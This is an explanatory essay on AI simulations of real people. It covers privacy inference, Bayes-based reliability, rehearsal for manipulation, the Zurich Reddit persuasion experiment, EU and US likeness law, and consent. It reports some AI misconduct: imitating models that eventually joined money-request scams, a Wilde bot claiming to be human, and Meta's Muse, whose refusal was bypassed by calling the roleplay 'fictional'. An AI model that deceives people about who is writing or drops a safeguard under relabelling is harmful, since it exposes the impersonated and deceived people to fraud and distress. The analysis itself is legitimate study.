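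Newer models are better at not naming a user's sensitive trait than at not hinting at it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants the memories of invented users, including records that pointed to a sensitive trait, and had them answer routine messages about travel, meals and meetings. In one example, an assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. A second model tried to guess the trait from the replies. When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the trait in less than 1 percent of cases, but the second model could infer it from at least one of five replies in 25, 16 and 16 percent of cases, respectively, excluding lucky guesses. A twin that speaks for its target could give similar clues to anyone who talks to it.

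Models also make up what they can't infer. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the person's flat. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 percent of the claims about the person had no support in the facts. Most of these unsupported claims were inventions, and about a quarter were stereotypes. The rate ranged from 27 percent on the most concrete task to 59 percent on the most imaginative. Some tasks practically required invention, since nobody can describe a flat from someone's job and hobbies. But asking a model to answer as a particular person encourages invention in the same way.

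People may not notice errors in a profile of themselves. In a pilot study, *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki and Tahara, 2026), 15 ChatGPT users asked GPT-5.2 to profile them and rated about 72 percent of its inferences as correct or nearly so. In its slower reasoning mode, the model declined to infer a place of origin for seven of them, but never declined to judge anyone's personality or values. Judgements about personality and values are the hardest to check, and most people will find something true in a vague description of their character.

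### What a yes says about one person

Suppose an employer has twins of 1,000 employees and asks each twin whether it is looking for another job. In this invented example, 5 percent of the employees are actually looking. The twins say yes for 70 percent of those who are looking and 10 percent of those who aren't.

| | Twin says yes | Twin says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for another job | 35 | 15 | 50 |
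| Not looking | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an employee is looking if their twin says yes:

```
                          0.05 × 0.70
P(looking | yes) = ───────────────────────────── ≈ 27%
                   0.05 × 0.70  +  0.95 × 0.10
```

A yes from a twin makes it more than five times as likely that yes is the true answer for that employee, but it is still wrong for nearly three-quarters of the 130 employees whose twins answered yes. The twins are right about 890 of the 1,000 employees, so a seller could truthfully advertise 89 percent accuracy, even though answering no for everyone would be 95 percent accurate.

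The same twins can still give an excellent estimate for the whole company. The employer sees 13 percent of twins say yes. If a trial with real employees has revealed the two error rates, the employer can correct for them:

```
(0.13 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 5%
```

That exactly matches the true share because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total, but an employee can still miss a promotion because of an error about them. So evidence that twins predict a population well doesn't justify using them to make decisions about individuals.

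The twins expose a secret held by the 35 employees they correctly flag, and they give the 95 they wrongly flag a false reputation for disloyalty, which is hard to disprove because nobody can produce evidence of not wanting to leave. More accurate twins would reduce the second harm but increase the first. If they flagged 90 percent of the employees who are looking to leave and 2 percent of the others, they would flag 45 people correctly, ten more than before, and 19 wrongly, 76 fewer than before.

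How the employer may reasonably act on a 27 percent probability depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Offering all 130 employees a conversation about their careers does little harm to those who were happy where they were, but passing them over for promotion does real harm. A second yes would raise the probability to 72 percent if the errors in the two answers were independent. Asking the same twin again doesn't provide that independence, because the twin draws on the same material and tends to repeat its mistakes.

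Real error rates can be much higher than in this example. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine models could predict 1,000 people's answers to questions about sharing data with chatbots and AI agents, mostly on four- or five-point scales. The models received facts such as each person's demographics, experience with AI and general attitude to privacy. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4 percent of the answers. An operator who wants to know whether a target would object to some use of her data would do better to ask her than to simulate her answer.

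### Rehearsing on a model of someone

Profiling can also help an operator influence the target. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a job applicant who practises on a model of the interviewer. The applicant tries a boastful manner, then a modest one, and learns which parts of their career to mention or leave out. The model might also reveal that the interviewer likes baseball, has two dogs and went through a difficult divorce, and the applicant can work these details into the conversation. Someone could prepare for a negotiation or a first date in the same way.

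One objection is that people have always studied each other. Chess players go through their opponents' old games, applicants look up their interviewers, and someone going on a date may ask a mutual friend what to talk about. The interviewer may also benefit if the applicant learns to present relevant experience clearly.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues reply that a model changes what preparation can achieve. A chess player who studies an opponent's old games has to work out how the opponent would handle a new position, which takes time and skill. A model can predict this, possibly better than a person could. The player can also take back a move and try another, or have a superhuman chess program search for weaknesses. McIlroy-Young and colleagues leave open whether this works better than ordinary training.

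People usually have to reveal something of themselves to find out what influences someone, and a clumsy attempt may end the conversation. Rehearsing with a model removes this risk, so a job applicant can fail 50 times without the interviewer knowing. Such rehearsal seems worse before a date, where people are trying to build trust, than before a business deal. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compare it to the film *Groundhog Day*, in which a man relives the same day and uses what he learns to win a woman over. They add that the advantage partly depends on the target not knowing about the rehearsal, so training the model only on public data doesn't settle whether it needs the target's consent.

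A rough calculation shows how much repeated trials could matter. Suppose a salesman has 20 pitches, each with an independent 10 percent chance of persuading a particular customer. If he can make only one pitch, his chance of success is 10 percent. If he could first test all 20 on a perfect twin of the customer, the chance of finding at least one that works would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Suppose instead that the twin is as unreliable as the employer's, accepting 70 percent of the pitches that would work and 10 percent of those that wouldn't. A pitch that the twin accepted would still have about a 44 percent chance of success.

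A twin too inaccurate to justify a decision about someone could therefore still be useful for manipulating them, because the salesman loses little when its predictions are wrong. Real twins may not be even that good, since the Columbia study found them poor at predicting reactions to anything new, and a sales pitch is usually new. If a twin's reactions were unrelated to the customer's, rehearsal would leave the salesman's chances at 10 percent.

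### The University of Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich used profiling to try to persuade people who didn't know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who shift their view.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes three versions, assigned at random. In the generic version, models saw only the post. In the personalised version, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third version used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The models wrote 16 candidate replies for each post, another model chose the best, and a researcher checked it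 for harmful content. The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478.

| Version | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Trained on past successes | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary human comments | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The large gap is between AI and human comments, but the comparison is uneven because the AI comments were picked as the best of 16 drafts and the human comments weren't. Some AI comments also relied on invented experiences, with accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A delta also doesn't show whether someone who found an argument good that day still thinks so a month later.

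Inferring people's traits made a difference of 1.2 percentage points. If the three groups were about the same size, the true effect could be between roughly 7 points worse and 10 points better. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that profiling helped, but it was too small to rule out a useful effect.

The researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators about the study only afterwards. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, replied that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum. The moderators also reported that the ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting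 it. Swissinfo reported that the university's ethics committee considered four tests in April 2024, and that this was the only one involving AI bots.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers' university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, but said the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Reddit threatened legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, and the researchers decided not to publish.

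Someone who asks strangers for counterarguments about teachers' pay hasn't asked anyone to work out their ethnicity. This objection applies even though the users had invited debate and their old posts were public, and even if the profile had no effect on them. If anything, a useless profile is harder to defend, because it has no benefit to weigh against the intrusion.

### Whether tailoring makes persuasion more effective

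Larger experiments suggest that tailoring political messages does little to make them more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write messages for more than 8,000 people, some tailored to the reader's demographics and politics. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones weren't reliably more persuasive than the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation changed people's views by less than one percentage point on average, much less than training a model to persuade or telling it to use plenty of facts.

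In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024), people debated either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than a human opponent when it had a few personal facts about the participant, but not reliably more persuasive without them.

These studies used a handful of facts about each person, much like the demographic personas that barely distinguish one person from another. None tested rehearsal on a twin built from a long interview or years of messages. The null results are therefore good evidence against the usual fears about targeting by age and party, but weaker evidence about what someone could do with a detailed model of one person.

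### European law on inferences

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. By that reasoning, a prediction of how a named woman would vote is her personal data, even though she never supplied it.

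Stricter rules apply to data that reveal political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, and the Court has interpreted "reveal" broadly. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, it held that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation. In a 2023 case against Meta, it held that the stricter rules apply whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024, it treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else. An operator therefore can't escape these rules because its twins are often wrong.

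It is hard to limit what counts as political data. If posts about religion or science can indicate how someone votes, almost any text might qualify, and companies could process hardly anything without explicit consent or another special justification. Simulated answers are easier to classify than the raw text, because an operator who asks a twin how its target would vote is plainly seeking a political opinion.

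Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects people better against the collection of data than against conclusions drawn from it. A right to correct false data does little against a prediction nobody can verify. They proposed that anyone drawing a high-risk inference should have to explain beforehand why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person affected could then challenge the inference. The employer in the example would probably fail on reliability, because a predicted yes is usually wrong. A company with much better twins would still have to explain why an interview about someone's life is an acceptable basis for judging their loyalty.

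The GDPR already limits some uses of such predictions. Article 22, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives people a qualified right to avoid decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if the effects are legal or similarly significant. A manager who reads a twin's answer before rejecting an applicant could say that a human made the decision. The EU Court of Justice weakened that argument in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company that sells twins' answers about job applicants could be in the same position as SCHUFA.

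The definition of personal data, by contrast, has been narrowing. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court confirmed that whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR. Such a test could help a client that receives only answers from unnamed twins, but not a campaign that asks about a named voter, because the campaign already knows who she is.

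## Impersonating people in conversation

An operator who uses a twin to profile someone knows that the answers come from a machine. But if the twin talks to the target's friends, colleagues or fans, they may believe they are talking to the target.

Imitation depends on how closely the output resembles what the target would write, while impersonation depends on who other people believe wrote it. A parody of a novelist that appears under the parodist's name imitates the novelist without impersonating them. A text message from an unknown number that begins "Hi Mum, I've lost my phone" impersonates the recipient's child with hardly any imitation.

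### Three tests of imitation

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, had 114 people hold three-minute text chats with someone they knew or with a model imitating that person. The study included more than 1,000 chats and 12 targets, the people being imitated. Participants knew that some of their partners would be models, and after each chat they learned whether they had been talking to one. The researchers gave some models a sample of the target's messages in the prompt. They fine-tuned the others, all versions of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, on the target's messages. All the models in the table could also look up facts from the target's past conversations.

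| Who was writing | Chats in which participants believed it was the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.4% |
| o1, prompted | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25.0% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25.4% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35.1% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the fullest set of messages | 44.4% |
| The real person | 70.5% |

With 500 examples of a person's replies, the small model did as well as the best prompted one. Real people convinced their own friends and relatives only 70.5 percent of the time, so that is the figure to compare the models with. Suppose that half of someone's chats are with a friend and half are with the best imitation. Of the chats that they accept as genuine, the share that really are genuine would be:

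```
70.5 ÷ (70.5 + 44.4) ≈ 61%
```

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Judges saw the volunteer's real reply to a question mixed with replies from several simulations, and ranked the replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written each. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

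The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any simulated one. The strangers didn't, and they significantly preferred the replies of one system, which could look up the volunteer's old messages but hadn't been trained to write like the volunteer, to the real ones. The friends ranked systems of this kind lowest. Strangers can only judge whether a reply suits the sort of person in the profile, and a model can produce such a reply without resembling the individual. Something similar may happen with public figures. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a 2026 study led by Steffen Herbold, which found that imitated contributions to the BBC debate programme *Question Time* came across as more authentic, relevant and coherent than the originals.

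A test called the Personal Imitation Game used the message archive from which Wellyanto and colleagues built a system. A judge chats with two players for up to ten minutes and has to say which of them is a particular friend. The other player is pretending to be that friend. When all the players were human, judges chose correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, little better than guessing.

The researchers then brought in the system without telling the judges, who were 20 friends of the lead author. In ten rounds, the system and one of his friends pretended to be him, and the judges chose the system seven times. In 20 rounds, the system played against the lead author himself, and the judges chose him 13 times.

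Neither the 7 to 3 split nor the 13 to 7 split shows who was more convincing. Coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the first about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as the second about a quarter of the time. If friends can pick out the author 65 percent of the time, researchers would need roughly 85 rounds to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that ability. The author was also at a disadvantage because he was answering two chats at once, while a separate copy of the system handled each.

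All three teams used models that are now old or small, so current ones would probably do better. Wellyanto and colleagues summarise tests of whether a model can pass as human, in which the best GPT-4 prompt succeeded in 49.7 percent of games and GPT-4.5 in 73 percent, though the set-ups differed. But passing as a particular friend also requires knowledge of that friend, which a better model doesn't automatically have.

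### What gave the systems away

The prompted models in the study by Shi and colleagues were too polished and enthusiastic. The fine-tuned ones had the right tone but sometimes changed the subject or their opinion abruptly. Shi and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from real chats, in which people react to events outside the conversation.

In the Personal Imitation Game, participants mostly recognized the system because it overdid the author's habits. It used too many emojis, opened three messages with "Yo bruh", and wrote "let's gooooo" early in a chat, though the author tends to write it at the end. It was also too agreeable. One participant called his partner incompetent, got no reaction, and became suspicious because the author would have pushed back. The instruction to stay on topic may have caused some of this. The model was also instructed not to repeat messages, but participants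 still noticed repetition.

These failures are mostly of style, but the system also had trouble with what the author knows and thinks. It rarely invented facts about the author but seldom used the ones it had. In one chat, a mention of New Orleans convinced a judge that he was talking to the real author, because the two had been there for a bachelor party. The system received the same exchange but missed the reference.

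Guo and colleagues found that style and substance depend on different techniques. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where brevity and tone matter, while looking up old messages helped most with opinions and preferences. When asked about films, the fine-tuned model gave a short answer in the volunteer's style, saying it liked mysteries and science fiction. The model with access to old messages named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. Systems that combined both techniques did best with the volunteer's friends.

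Shi and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they added their look-up system to the fine-tuned model. On personal topics, the model's average rating for how human it seemed rose from 3.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. On general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the rating fell from 3.5 to 3.2, because the model sometimes forced remembered facts into the conversation.

A person's writing style is harder to protect than the memories they share with others. Anyone can sample the style from a few hundred public posts, whereas shared memories are usually in private messages. An outsider's imitation is therefore likely to match the style but include few of the memories, which is enough to fool a business contact but not a sister.

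Style also changes with the audience. Early versions of the author's system that drew only on messages to his family were polite and reserved, while one that drew only on his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. A system that draws on the wrong messages could embarrass the person it imitates by producing sentences that closely resemble ones they really wrote.

### Suspicious judges and ordinary life

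Participants in both chat experiments were looking for an impostor. In ordinary life, people assume that a message from a friend's account comes from the friend, so Wellyanto and colleagues expect a system that passes their test to fool people more easily outside it. Their 20 judges knew that one player was pretending, but when asked afterwards, only 6 said they had suspected that any player might be an AI.

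In the study by Shi and colleagues, people took the real person for a machine in 29.5 percent of chats. Nobody could stay as suspicious as a test participant for long in everyday life, because someone who doubted their friends' messages this often would soon lose some of those friends.

An impostor doesn't need to convince everyone. Suppose each of a target's friends has an independent 25 percent chance of being fooled, the rate for the best prompted model. If the impostor writes to ten of them, the chance of fooling at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent. The chance would be lower if the friends warned each other.

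Other features of the experiments made detection harder than it is in real life. The chats were short, the topics were fixed, and the Personal Imitation Game barred questions that would have made it too easy, such as what the judge had given the target for their last birthday. Someone who gets a strange message can ask such a question or call the supposed sender. Participants in the study by Shi and colleagues who asked about that week's news or their partner's surroundings consistently identified the models. Questions about the news are less useful now that chatbots can search the web, but a model still can't observe the target's surroundings. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work, since the models stayed in character.

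Even friends and siblings had trouble telling the imitation from the real person if they seldom texted the target. People who frequently texted the target did better.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether models would ask for money while imitating someone. Many refused a direct instruction, but all eventually took part in some version of the scenario. In one exchange, a model imitating a student after a car crash wrote to the student's mother about more than $2,000 in medical bills. It added that she and the student's father had helped pay for the car, which makes the story more believable.

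Real fraud often succeeds with much less. In 2022, Australia's consumer regulator reported that more than 1,150 people had lost a total of A$2.6 million to "Hi Mum" messages in seven months. The senders posed as a son or daughter with a new phone, usually without knowing anything about the family. Better imitation doesn't guarantee success. In June 2025, someone used AI to copy the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Officials said the attempts failed.

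The main danger is therefore probably that software can hold a plausible conversation with many victims at once and answer their follow-up questions, rather than that fraudsters will write more convincing messages. An honest label would remove the harm, because the fraud consists of the victim's false belief about who is writing. No fraudster will attach one, so the label has to come from elsewhere, for instance a messaging service that marks automated messages.

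### When everyone knows it is a simulation

In August 2025, the writing tool Grammarly introduced Expert Review, a feature for customers paying $12 a month that commented on their drafts under the names of well-known writers and scholars. According to the complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc.* (2026), a user might see the words "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", a short biography of the investigative journalist, and a suggestion such as "Sharpen the opening". Clicking the comment brought up a note that the suggestion was "inspired" by her. Angwin learned about the feature from another journalist's article and sued on behalf of hundreds of people whose names it had used.

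Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, announced on March 11, 2026, that it was withdrawing the tool, and Angwin filed her complaint the same day. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) reports that Superhuman's chief executive apologised and said the tool had "missed the mark", but called the legal claims meritless.

The word "inspired" was an accurate but limited label. The philosopher John Kaag told Times Higher Education that it made no difference, because the company chose the names to make machine feedback seem more credible. A blunter notice, such as "Julia Angwin has not seen this text and did not write this comment", would have cleared up any confusion, but it would also have made customers wonder why Angwin's name was there. It wouldn't have answered her complaint that a company was selling subscriptions with her name and passing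 off its guesses about her opinions as her approach to writing. She also said the edits made sentences worse and more complex, according to LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026).

Superhuman sold its advice under the names of living people who earn their income from the same skill. That distinguishes it from teachers, who have always told students what Orwell would have cut, but the similarity counts in Superhuman's favour because nobody thinks teachers need permission from his estate. Kaag took part in a licensed version, recording 30 hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for the company Rebind, whose chatbot quotes it word for word. In the terms used here, Kaag's statements are supplied, whereas Angwin's were inferred.

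When a user asks Meta's chatbot Muse to play a real person, the user knows it is a simulation. *'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026) reports that the adult performer Vanniall, who had heard from fans that they practised talking to her with chatbots, posed as a fan and asked Muse to play her at a convention. Muse first summarised her public statements, including her complaint about AI imitations of her. It refused to play her as someone who never says no, saying "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." But it agreed to play a "fictional" version that was otherwise identical, and this version went along with every advance.

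Here the label made things worse, since calling the character fictional removed the safeguard. Vanniall had recently had to fight off a fan at a real convention, and she wanted to see whether Muse would discourage such behaviour. She steered this single test herself, so it doesn't show how often this happens, and Cole gives no evidence that rehearsing with a chatbot makes anyone more likely to ignore a refusal in person. The objection doesn't depend on such evidence, though, because the simulation depicted her agreeing to something she refuses, for a man who may soon meet her in person. People are free to imagine such scenes, but a company that supplies them on request is doing more than letting people imagine them.

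Chatbots can impersonate dead people, who can't object. Jennifer Crecente was a high-school student in Texas when her former boyfriend murdered her in 2006. In October 2024, her father, Drew Crecente, found a chatbot with her name and yearbook photograph on Character.AI, a site where users create characters for others to talk to. It presented her as a video game journalist, apparently because her uncle is one. The company removed the bot for breaking its rules on impersonation.

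Strictly speaking, the bot may not have impersonated anyone, because the site told users that characters' statements were made up, and most users had never heard of the woman it portrayed. That label did not address her father's objection to strangers using his murdered daughter's name and face as a toy. A privacy rule that protects only true information would not have covered this harm, because nearly everything the bot could say about her was invented.

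What a character says can also contradict a label on the page. In November 2026, Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape*, asked an Oscar Wilde bot on the same site whether it was human, and it replied "I am quite human, I assure you". Few people will believe they have reached Wilde, who died in 1900, but the same answer from a bot using a living private person's name could easily mislead someone. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and Phillips warns that a buyer could acquire its users' conversations.

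### Where likeness law stops

Most American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. New York's version, as quoted in the Angwin complaint, forbids using "the name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice of any living person" for advertising or trade without written consent. California has a similar statute, and its courts have also developed a separate right. To win a claim under the court-developed right, a plaintiff must show that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity without consent and gained an advantage from it, and that the plaintiff suffered an injury.

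Both states protect names, so these laws can cover a simulation that produces only text. They don't mention writing style, opinions or manner of speaking. If Grammarly had offered the same advice from "a prize-winning technology reporter", Angwin would have had a much weaker case, even if the model had drawn on the same articles.

Voices are better protected. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), two voice actors accused a company of selling AI clones of their voices. The judge let their claims under New York's civil rights law go ahead but dismissed their federal trademark claims. Publicity claims can also succeed for people who aren't famous. According to Law360's *Spokeo Reaches $10M Settlement In Right Of Publicity Row*, the people-search site Spokeo agreed to pay $10 million to settle claims that it had used people's details in teaser profiles to sell subscriptions. A settlement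 sets no precedent, but a company that advertises twins of named individuals should take note.

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right for everyone, famous or not. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, explains that the bill would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised digital replica of someone's voice or visual likeness. A text-only chatbot that writes as Dennis Orrell replicates neither, so the bill would not cover the three experiments above or Expert Review.

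It hasn't become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026, although Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* notes that three Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, raised concerns about free speech. On September 30, its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass her deepfake bill in the full Senate, but Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

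Denmark's government proposed a comparable right in 2025, in an amendment to copyright law that it hoped to bring into force on March 31, 2026. People could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their physical characteristics, such as face and voice, with exceptions for satire and parody. The right would last until 50 years after death. It would again not cover text-only simulations.

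Other laws deal with deception. California has made it a crime since 2011 to impersonate a real person online, credibly and without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. That law applies to text, but not to a simulation with an honest label. The table shows how the three kinds of law would probably apply to simulations that produce only text:

| Use | Right of publicity | NO FAKES | California's impersonation law |
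|---|---|---|---|
| A company sells advice under a living writer's name | Probably covered | Not covered | Covered only if users believe it and the company means to harm or defraud |
| A fraudster writes to a woman's parents as their daughter | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A user posts a free, labelled chatbot of a former classmate | Uncertain | Not covered | Not covered |
| A company questions its own private twin of a customer | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

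It is unclear whether the law prohibits the chatbot of the classmate, because its creator earns nothing from it, though the site that hosts it may. New York's ban covers only living people, so it doesn't apply if the classmate is dead. A separate section protects the dead, but mainly performers and others whose names had commercial value, and few teenagers' names do.

Defamation law fills part of the gap. A simulated confession to a crime may damage the reputation of the person it is attributed to, whatever technology produced it. But a defendant can argue that no reasonable reader would take the confession as a statement of fact because it was labelled as simulated, and this defence is stronger the more openly the label discloses the simulation.

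### Satire, criticism and history

A law against attributing words to real people without their consent would ban a great deal of valuable work. Thucydides told his readers that he had written speeches for historical figures according to what he thought the occasion demanded, and novelists and playwrights have done the same ever since.

American courts protect even cruel parodies of public figures. In 1983, *Hustler* magazine printed an invented interview in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken incest with his mother. Small print at the bottom labeled it a parody. In 1988, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Falwell couldn't collect damages for the distress it caused him, because a public figure must show that the publication contained a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly. The Court feared that a looser standard would expose political cartoonists to lawsuits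 from the people they mocked.

Simulations can serve the same purposes. A voter could press a simulated senator on her record, and a student could argue with a simulated Wilde about his trial. Requiring consent would let the senator allow only flattering versions. Supporters of the NO FAKES Act have accepted part of this argument. According to Rep. Salazar's office, the bill's 2026 version adds safeguards for free speech and exempts libraries, archives and research institutions.

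A simulation differs from a parody in two ways that weaken the argument. Someone at *Hustler* wrote every line of the Falwell interview and could answer for it, whereas nobody reads a chatbot's reply before the user does. The magazine also printed a single text that Falwell could read and denounce, while a simulation produces different replies for each user, in conversations that its target never sees.

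Parody also exaggerates, which tells the audience that it is parody, but a realistic simulation lacks that signal. A newspaper is more likely to mistake a simulated senator's answer about farm subsidies for a real quotation if the answer is dull and plausible than if it is absurd. Obituaries made a similar mistake when they credited Mark Felt with a line written by a screenwriter. Historical simulations have the same problem, and a museum can reduce it by showing which sentences come from letters or diaries and which the model made up.

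The case for freely simulating real people is strongest for the powerful and the long dead, and it depends on there being something to criticise or learn. It gives little support for simulating a former classmate or a murdered teenager. A private person has no public record to criticise and usually no public platform for correcting what the simulation said.

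## Consent, access limits and other safeguards

The most obvious way to protect private people is to require their consent before anyone simulates them. This lets a person refuse, but her consent is informed only if she can foresee what operators will do with the simulation. Other safeguards limit what data an operator holds, who can question the simulation, or which answers other people see.

### What a target can foresee

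People who agree to a digital twin consent once, before the operator has decided what to ask it, so they can't read each question first and skip the ones they dislike, as survey respondents can.

The Stanford researchers tried to obtain informed consent despite this problem. The first version of their study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), reports that they worked on the procedure with their university's ethics board for more than six months. They told participants that the models "aim to simulate how [they] might behave in specific situations". They also warned that later users might inadvertently disclose personal details, and that the models "may become increasingly powerful over time" and infer more than they could at the time of the study.

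The second warning proved correct. Simulations built from the same transcripts were about four points more accurate with a 2026 model than with the 2024 one. Participants had accepted this possibility in general terms, but a general warning doesn't help anyone decide whether a twin should answer questions about abortion or debt.

An operator could let people exclude topics such as health or voting. This would stop direct questions about those topics, but answers on permitted topics can still reveal something about excluded ones, just as posts about religion can reveal a person's party. The operator could also ask for fresh consent before each new use. This would restore the person's choice, but if a company had to contact Dennis Orrell, the invented bus driver, before every question, it could ask him the question directly instead of simulating his answer.

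Some uses would be hard to predict from any consent form. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which people's twins make friends and work for companies. Users can set up a twin themselves, or the system can build one from their conversations, using a 22-dimension profile that includes loneliness and attachment style. In the paper's example, the system builds a twin of a user called Lily from her conversations, and the twin works as a high-school counsellor. Someone who had only agreed to chat with the system would be unlikely to expect their twin to be used this way.

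Consent is also weak protection for people who can't easily refuse. The philosopher John Danaher notes on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2024), that employers are proposing to make digital copies of their employees. An employee may fear that refusing will count against her, and agreeing doesn't make the copy's guesses about her loyalty less harmful.

### Withdrawing consent

Stanford participants can withdraw at any time, and the researchers promised that for 25 years after the study they would do their best to honour requests to remove data. The youngest participants were 18, so they will be in their early forties when the promise expires.

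Deleting a transcript also disables any simulation that uses it in a prompt. Withdrawal is harder after fine-tuning, but the method that Park and colleagues used in 2026 makes it manageable. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra numbers that change a model's output without altering the original model. If someone withdrew, they could discard the adapter and train a new one without that person's data. Doing this for every withdrawal takes computing time, but far less than retraining a whole language model.

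Withdrawal can't undo disclosures that have already happened. An employer who has read a twin's prediction will still know it after the twin is deleted, and other researchers may hold copies that only a contract can oblige them to delete. A right to withdraw also requires the operator to keep a link between each person and their record. Destroying that link would make the data more anonymous but withdrawal impossible.

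### Consent for the dead

The dead can't withdraw consent or respond to a use they didn't foresee, so their instructions need to be more detailed than a living person's consent. A will could allow a simulation for the family, forbid commercial use and set a date for deletion. Few people have left such instructions, and someone else has to decide for anyone who died before the technology existed.

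Relatives are the natural choice to give consent on behalf of someone who has died, because they usually knew the person and suffer most from a cruel or careless simulation. But their interests can conflict with those of the dead person or with each other's. A widow may want to talk to a simulation of her husband that his children find unbearable. A family's refusal may also keep valuable material from historians, and a permanent veto would let relatives block even a clearly labelled simulation of someone who died centuries ago.

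The relatives' veto could expire after a fixed period, as copyright does. This would let Jennifer Crecente's father block a chatbot of his murdered daughter without giving distant descendants control over simulations of historical figures. But a fixed period is a poor measure of harm, since relatives may still be grieving when it ends.

### From restricted agents to fixed answers

The Stanford team originally planned to let other researchers question its agents. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Joon Sung Park compares an agent to genomic data, which he thinks should belong to the person it describes. He promised participants an audit log showing what their agents were doing, and the right to remove an agent from every context in which it was operating. The terms in the November 2026 version of the study are narrower:

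| | 2024 plan | November 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Group results | Open to researchers | Open to everyone |
| Questioning the agents | Possible after a review | Simulations not released publicly |
| Individual answers to the fixed surveys | Not part of the open data | Real and simulated answers available to academics on application |
| Commercial use | Excluded by agreement | Excluded |
| Audit log | Visible to participants | Not mentioned in the data-access terms |

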